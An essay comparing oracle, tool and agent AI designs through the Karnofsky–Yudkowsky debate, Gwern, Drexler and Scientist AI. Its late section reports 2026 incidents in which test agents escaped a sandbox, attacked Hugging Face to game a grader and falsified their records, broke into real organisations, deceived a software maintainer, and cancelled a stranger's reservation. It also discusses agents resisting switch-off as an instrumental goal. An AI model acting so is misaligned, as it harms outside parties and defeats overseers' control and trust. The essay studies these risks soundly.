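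The safety bound covers one Predictor at a time, and the researchers leave deployments of several interacting Predictors to future work. If the chance of a dangerous Predictor were at most one in a billion in each run, the chance of getting at least one in 100 runs would be at most one in ten million. This calculation requires the assumptions to hold in every run, including that the dataset is neutral, meaning it does not favour a harmful outcome. The mathematical framework allows an earlier Predictor's answers to affect a later Predictor's training data, although no Predictor's answers can affect its own. The paper does not limit how much of a later dataset the earlier answers may influence, or analyse whether that dataset would still be neutral.

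## Oracles compared with tools and agents

Scientist AI is an attempt to get superhuman answers from a model that has no goals. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that almost all software already works without goals. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his long critique of Yudkowsky's research institute. Karnofsky complained that the institute assumed any general AI would be an agent and had neglected what he called tool AI.

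### A route planner that does not drive

Karnofsky's example of a tool AI is Google Maps. The program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the suggestion can change the settings and get another. The program plans routes far better than he does, but it has no incentive to trick him, because its scoring doesn't depend on whether he follows its advice.

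Karnofsky locates the difference between a tool and an agent in the second of two steps:

1. Both calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D.
2. The tool summarises this calculation for the user, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions scored well. The agent carries out A.

Neither of the tool's steps instructs it to make anything happen, so Karnofsky considered it a category error to say that a tool wants something. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong action first, but nobody should expect it to deceive on purpose. If scoring actions and taking them are separate steps in the code, programmers can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky believed these steps were separate in nearly all modern software. He suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves scoring possible actions before taking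 one.

He distinguished tools, which have no wishes, from the oracles he had read about. Those oracles were either hostile agents locked in a box or agents carefully designed to want to answer helpfully.

Karnofsky also answered several objections. He argued that if a tool needs more data, it can report which data it needs and why, and people can decide whether to collect them. A tool could even help improve itself for a fixed number of rounds, leaving people with a better tool. Another objection was that some people might still build agents to gain power before their rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone that reckless would ignore theories of safe AI too, so the remedy would be security measures to stop them.

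The chat assistants of 2025 and 2026 support part of his case. The model produces text, and separate code determines whether that text triggers an action, so developers can leave out the second step of an agent, which is carrying out the chosen action. But a language model does not perform the first step in a form people can inspect. It does not normally list possible actions with a score for each, and its code does not specify P.

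### Plans that people cannot check

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) agrees that such a system might turn out to be the best option, but not that it would be simple or obviously safe. He calls it a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle" and argues that it would need much the same machinery as an agent, including a model of the world and an understanding of what the user wants.

It would also have to search. Even a route planner can't examine every route, so it follows the promising ones and drops the rest. One standard method guarantees only that its route is within a known factor of the best. If that factor is 1.5 and the best route takes 40 minutes, the program might return one that takes an hour. For open-ended problems, the plan a system finds depends on both what the user asked for and which plans its search can easily generate. Computer scientists needed about 30 years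 of mathematics and programming to find a way to solve any position of a Rubik's Cube in 20 moves. Yudkowsky expects that a machine able to outdo them would also have to do original research and write new programs.

The summary is a harder problem. Deep Blue, a chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but the full reason would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an oracle supplied the DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people could not work out for themselves whether the protein would fold as promised. They could check by making and testing it, but testing comes late and might miss slow or rare effects.

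Designers could require plans that people understand, but they would then have to decide how to score an explanation. Yudkowsky uses an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he takes his own life. His death makes the prediction accurate and removes the disease at no cost. Scoring how good the outcome is instead would reward a false explanation that led the patient to do the right thing. Scoring his happiness would reward persuading him to take drugs. Yudkowsky does not claim that any one of these failures is certain.

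Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what summarising involves. Karnofsky sees a summary as a display, like a map. Yudkowsky thinks that to explain a complicated plan, a program must predict what the user will believe after each possible explanation and choose between explanations on that basis. Karnofsky's description still fits systems that only rank options by a stated criterion. Today's assistants are closer to Yudkowsky's description, because developers have trained them partly on ratings, so their explanations were rewarded for their effects on readers.

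### Why people might choose agents anyway

Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI because he thought most software made suggestions. Yudkowsky pointed out that people mainly notice the software they interact with. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without its driver's approval, and a trading program buys and sells shares in microseconds without anyone approving each trade.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016) develops this into an economic argument based on Amdahl's law, which describes how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. Suppose an AI takes 60 minutes to write a piece of software and a person takes 20 minutes to review it. If the AI becomes 60 times faster, the total falls from 80 minutes to 21, which is less than four times faster. The review now takes 95% of the time, and dropping it would cut the total to one minute. As the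 AI improves, its owner gains a larger proportional speedup from dropping the review.

People may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", a human and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves. Later the computer did most of the playing, and human partners who weren't grandmasters helped by picking from its suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because a human on the opposing team had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

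Gwern also argues that agents will give better answers, because a system learns more when it can choose its own data. Suppose a chemist wants to find, to within one milligram, the lowest dose at which a drug works, and she knows it is between 0 and 1,000 milligrams. If she chose evenly spaced doses in advance, she would need about 1,000 tests. If she uses each result to choose the next dose, she can start at 500, halve the range each time, and finish in ten tests.

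But a tool could recommend each dose and leave the chemist to test it, as Karnofsky proposed for missing data. She would still need only ten tests, and would lose only the time between each recommendation and the next test. For choices like this, the argument that agents are more intelligent becomes an argument that they are faster. Other choices are made entirely inside the computer. Gwern counts it as a form of agency when a model selects which parts of a question to concentrate on, or how long to keep calculating. An oracle could make both choices without choosing an answer for its effect on anyone.

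He also offers a short proof. An agent can limit itself to communicating, so it can do whatever a tool can, and it can also act when that helps. Given enough data to learn when not to act, it should perform at least as well as the tool. The proof covers only performance, and an agent that could limit itself to answering might not do so.

Events have supported Gwern's view of what people would want. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, laboratories are trying to make their AIs into agents because it makes business sense and users want it. The evidence on intelligence is mixed. Bengio describes how developers now use trial and error to teach models to reason before they answer and to use software tools. But the models see most of their data earlier, while learning to imitate a collection of human writing,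 and this gives them more encyclopedic knowledge than any person has. Tools have therefore gained considerable ability by learning from a fixed collection.

### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubts that anyone much needs a general superintelligent agent. People value AI for particular services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. No service requires every ability, so developers can build a separate system for each one. Developing new systems is also a service, and AI could do more and more of it. Together, the services could do anything a general agent could, although no single system would pursue broad goals.

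A familiar warning is that an agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that cancer research has never been a single task. Some people develop techniques, run experiments or model cells, while others allocate money, review proposals or treat patients. Separate AI systems could take over many of these jobs, while researchers, regulators and patients supervise the points where harm might occur. The systems could also criticise one another's proposals, which is harder to arrange inside one agent.

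Drexler accepts that competition will push people to let AI act where speed is critical, as in missile defence or share trading, but he expects humans to keep making strategic decisions. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and leaders usually have time to choose between them. They can also approve a plan in advance that allows a very fast response. Senior officials have good reason to keep their authority unless they are very confident that the AI shares their preferences.

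Drexler does not claim that a world of services would be safe. Services could help people with bad intentions, or harm people while pleasing them. He also thinks somebody will probably build a general agent unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want one.

His picture only partly fits current systems. He expected developers to assemble broad abilities from narrower components, but one general model can now translate, write software and answer medical questions, and developers can turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools. An agent that does one limited job, such as repairing a program, still fits his account, which always included agents with bounded tasks. But it has turned out to be much easier to make a general agent from a general answering system than from a collection of narrow services.

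### An oracle inside a loop

That step can be as simple as a few lines of ordinary code. Suppose a museum wants more visitors and somebody writes a program that repeats four steps:

1. It sends the oracle the goal, a record of what the museum has done so far, and the question "What should be done next?"
2. The oracle replies with one action.
3. The program carries out the action, for example by sending an email or buying an advertisement.
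4. The program adds the action and its result to the record, then returns to the first step.

In symbols:

aₜ = O(g, hₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ followed by (aₜ, rₜ)

Here g is the goal, hₜ is the record at step t, aₜ is the oracle's reply and rₜ is the result of carrying it out. The oracle, O, remains the same function throughout, without retraining, and still only answers questions. But the oracle and the program together select actions for their effect on the number of visitors, which makes the combined system an agent.

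The program could also use a predictor that never gives advice. It could list possible actions, get a forecast of visitor numbers for each, and carry out the one with the highest forecast. If the forecasts covered the next ten years, the highest-scoring actions might include getting more money or preventing the trustees from switching the program off, even if every forecast were honest. Both are familiar instrumental goals. The short post *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan a tool can offer may be to use the tool itself as an agent, since it may be its owner's most capable resource.

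If a curator replaces the program and does whatever the oracle tells her, the museum takes the same actions as before, only more slowly. In 2012 Yudkowsky admitted that he had not managed to state precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. Gwern describes drivers who follow a route planner as appendages of the software, and notes that their combined choices can change a city's traffic.

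In the automated version, the goal is a line of text in the program. Anyone with access can read it or replace "visitors" with "donations", and the same oracle will work for the new goal. But a short line leaves a lot unspecified, so the system's behavior depends on how the oracle interprets it. If the oracle counts people who come in only to use the toilets as visitors, the system will try to attract them.

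The curator wants more visitors, but she cares about other things too, and she wouldn't spread a rumour that a rival museum had closed. Her scruples protect the rival only if she is willing to disobey. The program would spread the rumour unless someone had written an objection into the goal or the oracle's training had supplied one.

A person who carries out an oracle's replies without question still does harm more slowly than a program would. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful and nobody notices in advance. A curator who carries out 20 replies a day will carry out a harmful one about every 50 days, while a program that carries out 20 a minute will do so about every 50 minutes.

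In both versions, the oracle stays the same only while nobody trains it on the results. If its developers rewarded replies that brought in visitors, they would be training it to choose words for their effects, and it might keep doing so when answering questions from outside the museum. Developers already train models on tasks that involve using tools, so today's agents are usually more than an unchanged oracle run in a loop.

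### What withholding direct action would have prevented

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped from an isolated environment, reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI and outside investigators published reports the following month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two of the investigators came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

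According to Lu and Bengio's summary of the findings in *AI Safety* (2026), some 700 agents joined the attack, out of about 1,200 that had been sharing over 70,000 messages and files. They had already found a way to produce correct answers without doing the work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. The grader checked only whether an answer was correct, so the agents were trying to evade a check that did not exist. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended task, then wrote, "Peers doing it. We should continue."

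An oracle that could only display text to a person would have had no direct way to reach Hugging Face. Copies that answered separately and kept no shared record could not have divided up the work either. The agents were supposed to work independently, so the incident fits Drexler's warning that connected AI services could develop risky agent-like behaviour nobody intended. However, OpenAI was testing whether the systems could carry out attacks, which an answer-only system could not have shown in the same way.

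The evidence from Anthropic is less favourable to oracles. Lu and Bengio report that Anthropic's agents gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security exercises. The agents had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected. One older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped. A person carrying out an oracle's suggestions in the same exercise might also have believed the machines were disconnected, and would have prevented the break-ins only if she had looked closely enough to see that the targets were real.

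In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, researchers gave agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. One agent tried to get harmful code into a real software project by deceiving its maintainer. The agent could not have contacted him without internet access, but an oracle without that access can still try to persuade whoever reads its answers.

The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation is the strongest case for having agents ask before they act, because the incident happened during ordinary use. In Lu and Bengio's account, the user had asked only whether the agent could move him up the waiting list. He immediately told it to reverse the cancellation, but it couldn't. If the agent had shown him its plan first, he would presumably have refused, and he could have judged the plan without technical knowledge.

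These cases show what agents have done, but not how often. The three security-test cases took place under unusual conditions, and the published accounts do not compare the agents with the same models limited to answering questions.

### Five points of comparison

The table compares the three kinds of system in their simplest forms.

| | Oracle | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the action? | The person who reads the answer | The person who reads the ranked options | The system |
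| What is it rewarded for? | Accurate answers, or answers that people rate highly | Accurate scores, if it is trained at all | Completing tasks |
| How fast can an error spread? | As fast as people act on the answer | As fast as people act on the ranking | As fast as the software runs |
| What can people check? | The answer and any reasons or sources that come with it | The criterion, the scores and the rejected options | The instructions beforehand and the record of actions afterwards |
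| What is lost in usefulness? | Speed, and work that needs many quick rounds of trial and error | The same, plus questions for which nobody can write down a criterion | Very little, except where people need to understand or approve each step |

A tool's main advantage over an oracle is that people can see what it is optimising. Part of an oracle's criterion is hidden because it depends on how the oracle interprets words like "best", but people can ask an oracle questions they do not know how to turn into a formula.

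The record of an agent's actions is useful only if it is accurate and someone reads it in time. Lu and Bengio report that the OpenAI agents developed ways to falsify their records, and that about 7% of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale. An OpenAI team noticed some unauthorised communication in May but did not recognise the wider danger. OpenAI later defined the incident as running from July 7 to July 13, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, but security monitoring did not trigger a broader inquiry until July 19.

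An oracle's errors can also spread quickly if enough people consult it. A hundred engineers who copy the same wrong flood estimate all make the same mistake, even with no AI agent involved. But each of them still has to decide to build a levee, and construction leaves time for somebody to object.

### Whether oracles could reduce the demand for agents

Oracles compete best with agents when human judgement is not the slowest part of the work. If an oracle takes a day to propose a drug, a committee takes two weeks to review the proposal, and the clinical trial takes three years, removing the committee would save just over 1% of the time. Drexler points out that laws and institutional rules usually require human oversight of such research anyway, so an agent that skipped this oversight would not be doing the job.

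A laboratory where robots run 100 small experiments a day is a different case. If a person spent half an hour reviewing each experiment, the reviews would take 50 hours a day, the full-time work of more than six people. Instead, someone could approve a whole batch at once, with limits on materials and doses, and let software choose the individual experiments. The laboratory would give up some human control for speed, but the software would still be much more limited than a general agent.

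Other demand comes from people who want a job done rather than advice about it. Gwern observes that people don't really want good directions and would rather arrive without driving. Even an excellent oracle doesn't help someone who wants her email answered while she sleeps.

An oracle could also assess the actions that agents propose, as Scientist AI's guardrail is meant to do. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the fault, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. The guardrail then allows the patch, blocks it or refers it to a person. Since most decisions would need no human review, this would avoid much of the delay that makes ordinary oracles uncompetitive.

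A predictor that stops harmful actions would also make agents more attractive, because companies would be more willing to connect them to payments, medical records or power stations. If the predictor stopped 90% of harmful actions and companies responded by using agents 20 times as much, agents would carry out twice as many harmful actions as before.
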